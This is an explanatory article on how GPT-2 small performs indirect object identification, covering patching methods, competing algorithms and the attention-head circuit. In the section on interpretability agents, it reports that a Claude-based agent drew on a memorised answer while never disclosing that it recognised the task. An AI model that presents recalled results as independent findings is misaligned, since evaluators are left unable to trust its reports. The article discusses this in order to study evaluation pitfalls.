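# The three-step algorithm for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and its revision

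## The task, the model and how such hypotheses are tested

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads an unfinished sentence that mentions a giver twice and a recipient once, and must complete it with the recipient's name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, gets this right. They proposed that it lists the names, drops the duplicated one and outputs the one that remains. They argued that a circuit of 26 components carries out this three-step algorithm. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections responsible for one behaviour.

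The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what procedure a trained network follows by examining its insides. IOI suited the field because it uses ordinary English, yet a person can write down a rule that solves it. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model, so there was little to compare it with at the time.

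### The sentence and its labels

S (for subject) is the repeated name, here John. IO is the name that occurs once, here Mary, and is the right answer. S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second mentions of John, and END is the position of the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

The two names can first appear in either order. If A is the IO name and B is the S name, the example is an ABBA prompt, because its names are Mary, John, John, and the answer is Mary. The BABA version is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its answer is also Mary. A rule such as "output the first name" would get every ABBA prompt right and every BABA prompt wrong.

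Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates in both orders, filling them with random picks from 100 English first names and from a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Each of these words is a single token, the unit of text that the model reads (a word or a piece of one), so each position in a template always has the same grammatical role.

### GPT-2 small

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The small version has 124 million parameters, though some papers still give 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. The notation 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

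For every token in the prompt, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another.

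A head does this with four learned matrices. At each position it multiplies the stream by three of them to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives a score for the pair, and a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1) converts the scores of all positions up to and including i into weights. Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

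weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ query(i) · key(j) ]

output(i) = sum over j of [ weight(i, j) × output matrix × value(j) ]

The head adds output(i) to the stream at position i. McCormick (2025) stresses that the head does two largely separate computations. Queries and keys determine which positions get weight, and the value and output matrices determine what a position contributes if it gets weight. If a head at END puts nearly all its weight on the word "Mary" and its value and output matrices copy names, it pushes the prediction towards "Mary". With other matrices, the same attention weights could have a different effect. Since END's query comes from END's stream, an earlier head that writes into that stream can change where a later head's weight goes. Much of the IOI circuit consists of connections like this one.

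After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at END and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of performance on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. A positive value means the correct name scores higher. Because of the softmax, a difference of d makes the IO name e^d times as probable as the S name.

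Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, which on a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the IO name a higher probability than the S name 99.3% of the time, but the IO name's average probability was only 49%. The second figure can be much lower because the model also gives probability to words other than the two names, such as "the" or "his", which are not mistakes about who received the drink.

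GPT-2 small is weak by later standards, but researchers still use it as a test case because it is small and many of them have already studied its internals. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included it for that reason in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and called IOI one of the most studied tasks in the field. In their tests, which scored only its most likely completion, it answered 92% of IOI prompts correctly, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems. They also warned that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

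### Algorithms as causal models

A good score is weak evidence of which procedure a network uses, since many procedures give the same answers. To test one procedure against the network, researchers write it as a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any algorithm can be written this way. The network can be too, with its activations as the variables. The algorithm's causal model is then a high-level hypothesis about the network's much larger one, which is harder to interpret.

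A toy example for IOI needs two variables between the prompt and the answer. *Names* holds the two names in the opening clause, and *Repeated* holds the name that appears again. The answer is the member of *Names* that is not *Repeated*. In the example sentence, *Names* is Mary and John, *Repeated* is John, and the answer is Mary.

The test is an interchange intervention, in which we set a variable to the value it has on another input and check the output. Here the base prompt is the example sentence, and the source prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where *Repeated* is Mary. If we set *Repeated* to Mary on the base prompt and leave *Names* unchanged, the rule's answer becomes John.

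To perform the same operation on the network, the experimenter has to guess which part of it represents *Repeated*, say the output of one particular head at S2. The experimenter runs the network on the source prompt, saves that head's output, runs the base prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own, and checks which name now has the higher logit. If it is John, the network's answer matches the algorithm's, which is some evidence that the head's output plays the role of *Repeated*. If it is still Mary, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

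One possibility is that the head carries related but different information, such as the place where the repeated name first stood. In the source prompt just used, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", Mary comes second in the opening clause, as John does in the base prompt. A head that carried only the place would therefore carry the same information in both runs, and the answer would stay Mary. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of information in GPT-2 small, so the rival is a serious one. Whether an experiment can tell the two apart depends on the source prompt. The base prompt here is always the example sentence, where John is repeated and stood second:

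| Source prompt: opening names, then giver | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Answer if the head carries the name | Answer if the head carries the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, then John | John | second | Mary | Mary |
| Mary and John, then Mary | Mary | first | John | John |
| John and Mary, then Mary | Mary | second | John | Mary |
| John and Mary, then John | John | first | Mary | John |

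Changing the giver, as in the second row, flips the answer as both hypotheses predict, so this test alone cannot tell them apart. The last two rows distinguish them, and the third row is the source prompt of the worked example above.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such interventions in which the network, after the swap, gives the same output as the algorithm. At 100% the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of the network over the inputs tried, and lower values measure how closely it approximates the network. If base and source are always the same prompt, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on answers. Over the four rows above, a score of 50% is no evidence for the name algorithm, because a network that carried only the place would also agree with it half the time. So would a head whose output made no difference, since the algorithm predicts no change in two of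 the rows.

Writing the algorithm down this way also exposes gaps in it. If the source prompt is about Alice and Bob, forcing *Repeated* to be Bob eliminates neither Mary nor John, so the toy rule gives no single answer. A complete model needs a rule for that case.

A failed test can mean that the algorithm is right but the guess about location is wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "P and Q" without error, outputting true when its final sum is above zero. The network holds P and Q separately, along directions rotated 20 degrees from the individual neurons. The natural guess, that the first hidden neuron stands for P and the second for Q, therefore fails when P is swapped from the source input (true, true) into the base input (false, true).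 The algorithm gives true. In the network, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps its base value of 0.94, so after subtracting the built-in threshold of 1.8 the sum is −0.26, which is false. Swapping along the rotated directions gives agreement every time. The paper's method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a rotation to find such directions.

### Activation patching

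Researchers who study circuits usually call the network half of this procedure activation patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms, although other authors use "patching" more broadly. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as running the model once on each of two prompts, a source and a target, and then a third time on the target with one activation taken from the source run. For the IOI sentence, a natural pair is the base prompt and "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The experimenter repeats the third run for every head and records how far each patch moves the logit difference from its value on the base prompt.

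*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying affects what an experiment can find. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original shows which ones the behaviour needs, since patching those breaks it. Copying from the original into the altered prompt shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can supply the right name alone, breaking one changes nothing, so the first method misses both, while restoring either one brings the name back. If the behaviour needs both heads at once, breaking either one disrupts it, but restoring one at a time finds neither. GPT-2 small does have redundant heads on IOI.

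Heimersheim and Nanda use IOI to show that what patching finds depends on how the prompt is altered. Swapping in new names while keeping the grammar locates where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing only the second "John" with a third name locates the parts of the model that depend on a name being repeated. A patching result reflects only the differences between the two prompts, so it cannot show how the model handles what they share. Mueller and colleagues go further and argue that the altered prompt largely defines the task.

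### Path patching

Patching a head in the ordinary way also changes everything downstream of it, so a fall in the logit difference does not show whether the head acts on the output directly or through a later head. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which restricts the change to the direct connections between one sending head and a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the logits are computed.

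The altered prompt in their experiments replaces the names with three unrelated ones, along the lines of "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar survives, but nobody is named twice and no single person is the obvious receiver. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the IOI prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the three-name prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sending head set to its three-name output and every other head frozen at its IOI output. Let the MLPs recompute, and save what arrives at the receiver.
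4. Run the IOI prompt once more with only the receiver's input set to that saved value, let everything after it compute normally, and read off the logit difference.

The third run freezes the other heads, which blocks every route through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so a route through MLPs still counts as direct. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large fall in this average means that the connection carries information the model needs for the task. They traced the circuit backwards from the logits, asking at each stage which heads feed the ones already found.

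### Mean ablation

Testing whether a proposed circuit is enough by itself requires switching off everything outside it. Mean ablation does this by replacing each outside head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps what they share. For a head that writes "Mary" on the example sentence, the average no longer favours Mary but still carries the information that a name belongs there. Setting the output to zero works less well because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of this method noisy.

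The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve that information, and the ablated heads would still supply a clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, in which no name repeats. They also took each average within a single template, so that a head's output at a verb was not mixed with its output at a noun.

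Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from a specific altered prompt to ablation, partly because patching tends to leave the model closer to its normal state. Ablation can, for example, replace a head's output with an average of many activations, which the head may never produce on any actual sentence.

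## Writing the three steps from the task

All of these tests need a candidate algorithm to compare with the network. For IOI, a reader of English can propose one without looking inside the model, which is a large part of why Wang and colleagues chose it. They wanted a linguistically meaningful task that "admits an interpretable algorithm". Each prompt also has one right answer, so a script can generate and score thousands of examples.

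### Why this task

The team wanted to study a real language model because findings from one seemed more likely to carry over to other models than findings from a small network trained on a toy problem. Within GPT-2 small, they looked for a "crisp, algorithmic" task and avoided behaviour that rests on loose associations between words. They argued that a task requiring discrete steps is more likely to produce discrete parts in the network, which a researcher can then find, and more likely to run through a single circuit than through an ensemble of partial ones.

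They acknowledged the drawback of their approach, which they called "streetlight interpretability" after the joke about the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They picked a task on which they expected to succeed, so IOI probably makes interpretability look easier than it is. They suspected that most behaviour in language models comes from many small heuristics spread over many components. A colleague who had helped them respond to peer reviewers later argued that the field's early reliance on algorithmic tasks may have drawn attention away from such heuristics.

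This selection also affects how much confidence the hypothesis deserves. A researcher who picks a task because it has a simple algorithm will look for that algorithm first in the results, and several simple algorithms give the same answers on IOI.

### What the templates hold fixed

Most of the 15 templates describe an outing and then a gift. Nine of the 15 use two sentences ("Afterwards, John and Mary went to the park. John gave a ring to"), and the other six use one. In two templates, the pair have a long argument and then one of them "said to" the other, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right that the subject gives an object to the IO in all their examples.

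All 15 have the same skeleton. The prompt mentions names exactly three times. Call the mentions x1, x2 and x3. The first two are different people joined by "and", and the third is one of those two:

x1 ≠ x2, and x3 = x1 or x3 = x2

The right answer is whichever of x1 and x2 is not x3, so a single algorithm is well defined over the whole dataset. It also follows that only two cases among the 100,000 prompts matter to a rule about names, x3 = x1 (BABA) and x3 = x2 (ABBA). The prompts otherwise differ only in the names, places and objects that fill the slots.

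That variety does help rule out simpler explanations, such as that the model might favour John over Mary whatever the sentence. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library for studying GPT-2-style models, is a notebook that re-creates part of the IOI analysis. It reports that one bias term just before the output raises John's logit by 1 relative to Mary's, which alone would make John about 2.7 times as probable as Mary. The notebook uses every pair of names twice, once with each person as the answer, so that this preference cancels out in the average.

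Although a single algorithm works for the whole dataset, the team thought GPT-2 small likely uses subtly different circuits for different templates. The logit difference varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean, and they had no good hypothesis for why. One author suggested that the object might matter. After "decided to give a bone to", the next words could well be "a dog", while "decided to give a kiss to" calls for a person. The algorithm deals only with names, so it doesn't account for the object.

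### The steps as pseudocode

For the example sentence, Wang and colleagues' three steps are to identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove every name that is duplicated (John), and output the one that remains (Mary). With typed variables, this becomes:

```
names      : list of Name     # every mention, in order, repeats included
duplicated : set of Name
answer     : Name

names      = all mentions of a first name in the prompt
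duplicated = { n in names : n occurs at least twice }
answer     = the only name in names that is not in duplicated
```

On the example, `names` is [Mary, John, John], `duplicated` is {John} and `answer` is Mary. Unlike in the earlier toy model, `names` has to include the second John, or there would be no repetition to find, and `duplicated` can hold any number of names.

The last line outputs the only remaining name, so the algorithm has no output if the removal leaves two names or none. In the 15 templates, the removal always leaves exactly one name. In the three-name prompts about Alice, Bob and Charlie, no name is duplicated, so all three remain.

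### Two wordings of the algorithm

In the introduction, where they explain their choice of task, Wang and colleagues first give the algorithm as "predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". Two sections later, they introduce the three-step version, which removes duplicated names, without commenting on the change.

The subject rule requires enough grammar to find the last clause and who is acting in it, but it doesn't involve comparing mentions. Duplicate removal only requires knowing which words are names and comparing their mentions.

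The subject rule is closer to why "Mary" is correct in English. If John were giving the drink to himself, the sentence would normally say "himself", so a name after "to" must belong to somebody else. The three steps rely instead on the giver's name being repeated, as it is in every template. In "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to", no name is repeated, so the three steps leave both names and give no answer. A reader who takes "he" to be John can still use the subject rule to answer "Mary".

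A reviewer at ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2023, also objected to the definition of the task. According to the colleague who helped with the replies, the draft said that such sentences should be completed with "Mary". The reviewer pointed out that the experiments instead measured whether the model gives Mary a higher logit than John. The colleague agreed, and recalled that the authors clarified the point only late in the review process. The conference's programme chairs separately asked the authors to discuss limitations more critically and to justify their claims or tone them down.

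The two definitions require different explanations. If the task is to complete the sentence, an explanation has to cover why the model predicts a name rather than a word such as "the". If the task is to prefer Mary to John, the score compares only those two names, so a model that gave "the" a probability of 90% would still pass if it gave Mary a higher probability than John.

The logit difference compares two candidates that the experimenter has already picked, but finding those candidates is step 1 of the algorithm. A mechanism that only lowered John's score would do well on this measure without ever listing the names. The logit difference therefore mainly tests steps 2 and 3.

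The published paper's introduction still says that the sentences "should be completed with" Mary, but the paper reports both the logit difference and the probability of the IO name. In the abstract on the conference's website, Wang and colleagues describe IOI as a task "that requires logical reasoning", a phrase the paper does not use. The phrase would have been hard to defend, because a rule as shallow as "pick the name that was not mentioned last" solves the task on every template. The abstract also counts 28 heads, while the paper counts 26.

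### Did the steps come before the experiments?

The match between the algorithm and the circuit, with one class of heads per step, would be a successful prediction if the steps were written before the circuit was found. Otherwise, it shows only that the steps describe the findings well.

Some of the evidence suggests that the authors had an algorithm in mind before they examined the model, since they chose the task because it had one. But the rule they give as the reason for their choice is the subject rule. They say only that the three steps suffice for the task, which anyone can check with pen and paper.

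Other evidence suggests that Wang and colleagues wrote the three steps after studying the circuit. They traced the circuit backwards from the output, so they first found the heads that carry out the last step. Elsewhere, they introduced the same three steps as a summary of what they had learned about the circuit. In the paper, each of the three main classes of heads corresponds to one step, which is consistent with either a summary written afterwards or a confirmed prediction.

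It is unclear from the authors' written accounts when they wrote the steps. Nanda recorded a walkthrough of the paper with three of them and published a long list of open problems alongside it, but the list does not cover this question. Most likely, the subject rule motivated the project and duplicate removal came out of the analysis, but this is an inference from the wording.

One prediction clearly came after the circuit. Since the model seemed to rely on detecting duplicates, the team reasoned that duplicating the IO name as well should cause errors. One author found prompts that did this after about an hour of thought. This is better evidence than the match between steps and heads, because the result could have contradicted the hypothesis. The authors concede that someone could have found the same prompts without the circuit, with enough effort.

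The TransformerLens notebook recommends reasoning about how a transformer might do the task before running anything. It warns against having no hypothesis and being overwhelmed by data, and against keeping a wrong hypothesis when the data contradict it. It then works through IOI as an example, but calls this "cheating somewhat" because its writer already knew the answer.

### Rival rules that fit every template

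The skeleton x1, x2, x3 makes it easy to write other rules with the same answers. In every template the third mention is the repeated name, the most frequent name, the last name mentioned and the subject of the last clause, all at once. Any rule that avoids a name with one of these properties outputs the IO name:

- **Drop duplicates.** Remove every name that occurs more than once and output the one left. These are the three steps.
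- **Other place.** Find whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair, and output the name in the other place.
- **Not the last name.** Output the name that differs from the last one mentioned.
- **Suppress the most frequent.** Count the mentions of each name, discard the name with the highest count and output the other.
- **Not the subject.** Output the name that is not the subject of the last clause, as in the paper's introduction.

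To separate them we need prompts that break the skeleton, and the simplest way is to mention Mary more often. The table gives each rule's answer on four prompts:

1. The example sentence, with Mary once.
2. "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to"
3. "When Mary and John went to the store, John thanked Mary and gave a drink to"
4. "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. Mary sat down. John gave a drink to"

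| Rule | Prompt 1: Mary once | Prompt 2: Mary twice, John named last | Prompt 3: Mary twice, Mary named last | Prompt 4: Mary three times, John named last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop duplicates | Mary | none left | none left | none left |
| Other place | Mary | unclear, both names repeat | unclear, both names repeat | unclear, both names repeat |
| Not the last name | Mary | Mary | John | Mary |
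| Suppress the most frequent | Mary | tie | tie | John |
| Not the subject | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |

The three steps leave no name to output on prompt 2, so they are compatible with almost any behaviour there, including a correct answer, until somebody adds a rule for the case. A natural rule to add is that the two names should get nearly equal logits. When Wang and colleagues ran prompts like prompt 2, GPT-2 small still gave the IO name the higher logit on most of them, by a smaller margin than usual.

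Mentioning John a third time does not distinguish the five rules, because they all give Mary for "Mary and John went to the store. John was tired. John gave a drink to". The team used prompts of this kind as a control, to check that the extra sentence did not itself cause any change.

"Drop duplicates" and "other place" fail on exactly the same prompts, so we can't tell them apart from the model's answers on these sentences alone. Distinguishing them requires an interchange intervention of the kind described earlier.

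Both rules can also be repaired in the same way, by taking "the repeated name" to mean the name that the last mention repeats, which a head at S2 could detect. On prompt 2 the last mention is John, who was second in the opening pair, so the repaired rule answers with the name in the other place, Mary. On prompt 3 the last mention is Mary, so it answers John. It now agrees with "not the last name" on all four prompts. Small changes in wording can therefore turn one rule into another, so it is risky to treat an English sentence as a precise hypothesis.

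A single attention head could suppress the most frequent name, though this may look like the least plausible of the five. According to TransformerLens, a model with only one attention layer probably could not solve IOI, because a head at END that puts weight 0.3 on each of two Johns produces the same output as one that puts 0.6 on a single John. The output doesn't show how many Johns there were, so the natural place to detect the repetition is at the second John.

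The arithmetic is right, but the model can use the count without representing it. Suppose a head puts weight 0.3 on each of the three mentions, and its value and output matrices lower the score of whatever name it attends to. It lowers John's score by 0.6 units and Mary's by 0.3, leaving Mary with the higher score, though nothing in the head represents the fact that John is repeated. On prompt 2 its effect on the two names would cancel out, and on prompt 4 it would favour John.

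A network could also follow several of these rules at once, because every head adds its output to the same residual stream. Its logit difference would then combine the rules' contributions. If one rule still picked Mary and another no longer contributed, the mixture would produce a smaller margin, as seen on prompts with two Marys.

### What the steps assume and leave open

The steps assume that the model's intermediate variables have names as their values. `duplicated` can be any of the 100 first names in the dataset, so on an IOI prompt it carries about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). A variable for "other place" has two values, first or second, and carries one bit.

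The steps also assume that something has already separated names from other words, which the templates also repeat. "To" often appears both in "went to the" and at the end of the prompt, and one template repeats the object, as in "got a ring at the park, John decided to give the ring to". A plain duplicate detector would flag "ring" along with "John". The model must either restrict the search to names first, as in step 1, or flag every duplicate and later ignore those that are not names. The steps describe the first order, but the task doesn't require it.

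The algorithm doesn't specify how the model represents duplication. The model could store the name John, mark the second "John" as a repeated word, or record the position of the first "John", and the same line of pseudocode would describe all three. Immediately after listing the steps, Wang and colleagues say that the heads that detect duplicates write the position of the duplicate. So even in the original paper, the circuit represents the variable that the algorithm calls a name at least partly as a position.

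The same goes for the word "remove". TransformerLens sketches two mechanisms that would both count as removal:

- The model copies all the names to END, and a later component subtracts the duplicated one. The notebook expects an MLP to do this, because cancelling a vector precisely is hard without a non-linear step.
- A head at END looks back over the names, and information about the duplicate keeps it from attending to John in the first place, so only Mary is ever copied.

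The second mechanism is more likely if the components that write most directly to the logits are heads that attend to Mary and not to John, and the first is more likely if they are MLPs. The notebook reports that the model uses the second mechanism, though the three steps would have been equally true of the first.

Finally, the steps do not specify when the model should use them. GPT-2 small predicts the next word after every word of its input, and a repeated name is usually a good guess. According to the notebook, significant parts of the model must determine whether to apply the procedure, since avoiding repeated names would be a mistake at, say, the start of the next sentence.

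### When the proposer already knows the answer

AI agents can now propose a function for each part of a circuit and design experiments to check it, as this section has described. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such a system on Claude Opus 4.1 (2025). For each head, the agent received 20 prompts and a set of interpretability tools, including activation patching. It listed a few hypotheses, ran experiments and revised them, averaging 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched.

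The team tested the system on six circuits from the literature, including IOI in GPT-2 small, and it appeared competitive with the human analyses. A simpler version, which received one fixed batch of results and could not run more experiments, did about as well.

The researchers then asked both models what they knew about the IOI circuit, without letting them run experiments or use the web. Claude listed heads in every main class, including all the heads in the two classes that matter most for the last two steps. In its preliminary notes, it wrongly stated that the repeated name is the correct answer, but its final answer was right on this point. During the actual analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader of those explanations would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew about the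 circuit.

GPT-5 also described the circuit from memory, with more mistakes. It credited the paper to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and named several wrong heads. Its most interesting error was in the algorithm. In its version, heads in the middle layers use syntax, such as which name is near the main verb and the "gave … to" construction, to work out which name is the subject, and then suppress that name. No component detects that a name occurs twice. GPT-5 had used the terms of the three-step circuit to describe the "not the subject" rule. The rule and the three-step algorithm give the same answer on every template, so the task's own examples would not expose the mistake.

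The agent's work on head 9.9, which copies the recipient's name, was similar. Its first hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient, retrieves whichever person is not acting, tracks the first-mentioned person, or follows a simple positional heuristic. None involved repetition. It concluded that the head promotes "the non-actor" after verbs such as "give" and "send". This is a fair description of what the head does on IOI prompts, but earlier heads, which the agent examined separately, identify the non-actor.

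The agent chose some of its experiments well. To find out whether position or identity matters more, it proposed a prompt beginning "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave", in which both names occur twice. This is the same kind of prompt as prompt 2 above, and it separates rules that agree on all 15 templates. Scoring the agent only on whether its conclusion matches the published one gives it no credit for choosing a useful experiment.

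Haklay and colleagues tried to measure how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its true experimental results with an increasing share of randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially once that share passed 70%, so the agent was not simply reciting from memory. Below that level accuracy barely changed, which could mean that the agent recovered the pattern despite the noise or that it filled the gaps from memory.

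Agreement with the published answer is weak evidence for judging a proposed hypothesis if the proposer may have read that answer. This applies to people too, as the admission in the notebook shows. The evidence is even weaker when the published answer has two wordings, because a judge could mark "not the subject" as wrong even though Wang and colleagues state it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and measure how much the model's output changes. On a score from −1 to 1, where higher means that heads within a group are more interchangeable than heads from different groups, the published grouping of the IOI heads gets 0.21 and random groupings average −0.28. This supports the grouping but doesn't show what the members of a group have in common. Two heads would be interchangeable whether they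 both passed on the name John or both passed on the position where John first appeared.

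## Matching the three steps to attention heads

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the logits for the heads that carry out the steps. At each stage they used path patching to find heads, with the three-name prompts as the altered input, and then checked separately what those heads do. The logits are a convenient place to start because each name has its own score, whereas the meaning of a vector in layer 5 isn't known in advance.

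### The heads that write the answer

The first stage tested the direct path from each head's output at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the logit difference.

The three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention, on average, on the IO name. The team guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to and called them Name Mover Heads. Over 500 samples, the attention a head gave to a name and the amount its output raised that name's logit had a correlation above 0.81.

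A second check used the heads' weights. The team took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had put all its attention there. They converted the result into logits and measured how often the name ranked among the top five tokens. This copy score was above 95% for all three Name Movers and under 20% for an average head.

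A Name Mover would therefore copy "John" about as readily as "Mary". The choice between them depends on where the head attends.

### The heads that redirect attention

Attention weights depend on queries and keys. Wang and colleagues expected the keys to contribute little, because the IO name comes early in the sentence. More strictly, information in GPT-2 only moves forwards through the text, so the residual streams at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot contain anything about the second "John". Their keys can mark a word as a name and record its position, but the information about which name is repeated has to come from the query at END.

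In the second stage, the researchers therefore patched the path from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries and let the Name Movers compute new attention weights. Patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) greatly reduced the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four S-Inhibition Heads because these heads normally reduce the Name Movers' attention to S.

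These heads work at END, and their attention to S2, the second "John", averages 0.51. Their output carries information about which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and the position matters more.

### The heads that detect the repetition

The word "John" at S2 does not by itself show that John has appeared before, so some earlier head must add this information to the residual stream there. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-Inhibition Heads' queries, keys and values, and found that the values mattered most and the queries had no significant effect. Four heads acting at S2 had notable effects, and they fell into two pairs.

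Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. The team called them Duplicate Token Heads.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went" in the example. This behavior is characteristic of Induction Heads, which researchers had already described in other models. In a text of the form "A B … A", an Induction Head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit, so that the model continues the pattern. The head can find B only because an earlier Previous Token Head has copied information about A into B's residual stream, where the Induction Head's query can match it. Path patching into the Induction Heads' keys identified two Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

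In the example sentence, an Induction Head would normally predict "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads instead use its output as a sign that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to the first mention. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this conversion happens.

The researchers tested these roles outside sentences with names by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier copy, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. For lack of time, the researchers did not examine the Duplicate Token Heads' weights to confirm that their queries and keys match identical tokens, or that their value and output matrices copy positions.

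Three more heads affect the S-Inhibition Heads through their keys: 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread over several words, and added them to the existing classes. The full circuit has seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1 |
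| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 | the word after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (much like Name Movers); 10.2, 11.9 (copy both names); 11.2; 9.7 | END | varies |

These add up to the 26 heads of the 2022 preprint. The published abstract gives 28, as does Wang and colleagues' abstract for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop, but neither identifies the extra two. Other researchers later reported in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) that they had recovered the published circuit with a different method, which removes or replaces whole paths through the model.

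### How well the steps fit the classes

Wang and colleagues present the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads as three classes "corresponding to the three steps of the algorithm". The order is right, since the heads that detect repetition come first, followed in later layers by those that redirect attention and then those that copy. However, some steps match their heads better than others.

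The third step, outputting the remaining name, matches the Name Movers well, and the copy score is direct evidence for it.

The second step, removing the duplicated name, takes at least two classes of heads. The Duplicate Token Heads (with the Induction Heads) detect the repetition, and the S-Inhibition Heads then change the query at END so that the Name Movers give "John" less weight. This only reduces the weight on "John", whereas the pseudocode removes the name from a list. The Name Movers put 0.59 of their attention on the IO name, and any of the remaining 0.41 that goes to "John" still copies "John".

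No class of heads is dedicated to the first step, identifying all the names. The Duplicate Token Heads, which a one-to-one matching would assign to this step, do not collect names. They act only at S2, and the random-token test shows that they respond to any repeated token. Head 0.10 comes closest to handling names specifically. On ordinary web text, it attends mostly to the current word, but when that word is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention. Wang and colleagues saw this by looking through examples and did not measure it.

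Each name stays at its own position, where the Name Movers can attend to it, and this takes the place of a list. The Name Movers must still have some way of preferring names to words such as "store", but the search could not have found it, because the three-name prompts have names in the same positions as the IOI prompts. A component that marks words as names gives much the same output on both, so patching it changes little, and mean ablation over the three-name prompts leaves its output nearly intact. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation instead. The first step is therefore missing partly because of the choice of reference prompts.

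A description closer to what the heads do would have them detect that the current word has occurred before, lower the attention that later heads pay to its occurrences, and copy the name that gets the most attention. This description doesn't involve listing the names or deleting any of them.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the correct name, a role that the three steps don't include. They attend to names as the Name Movers do but write in the opposite direction, with a copy score of 98% when the sign of their output is reversed. Removing both heads raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

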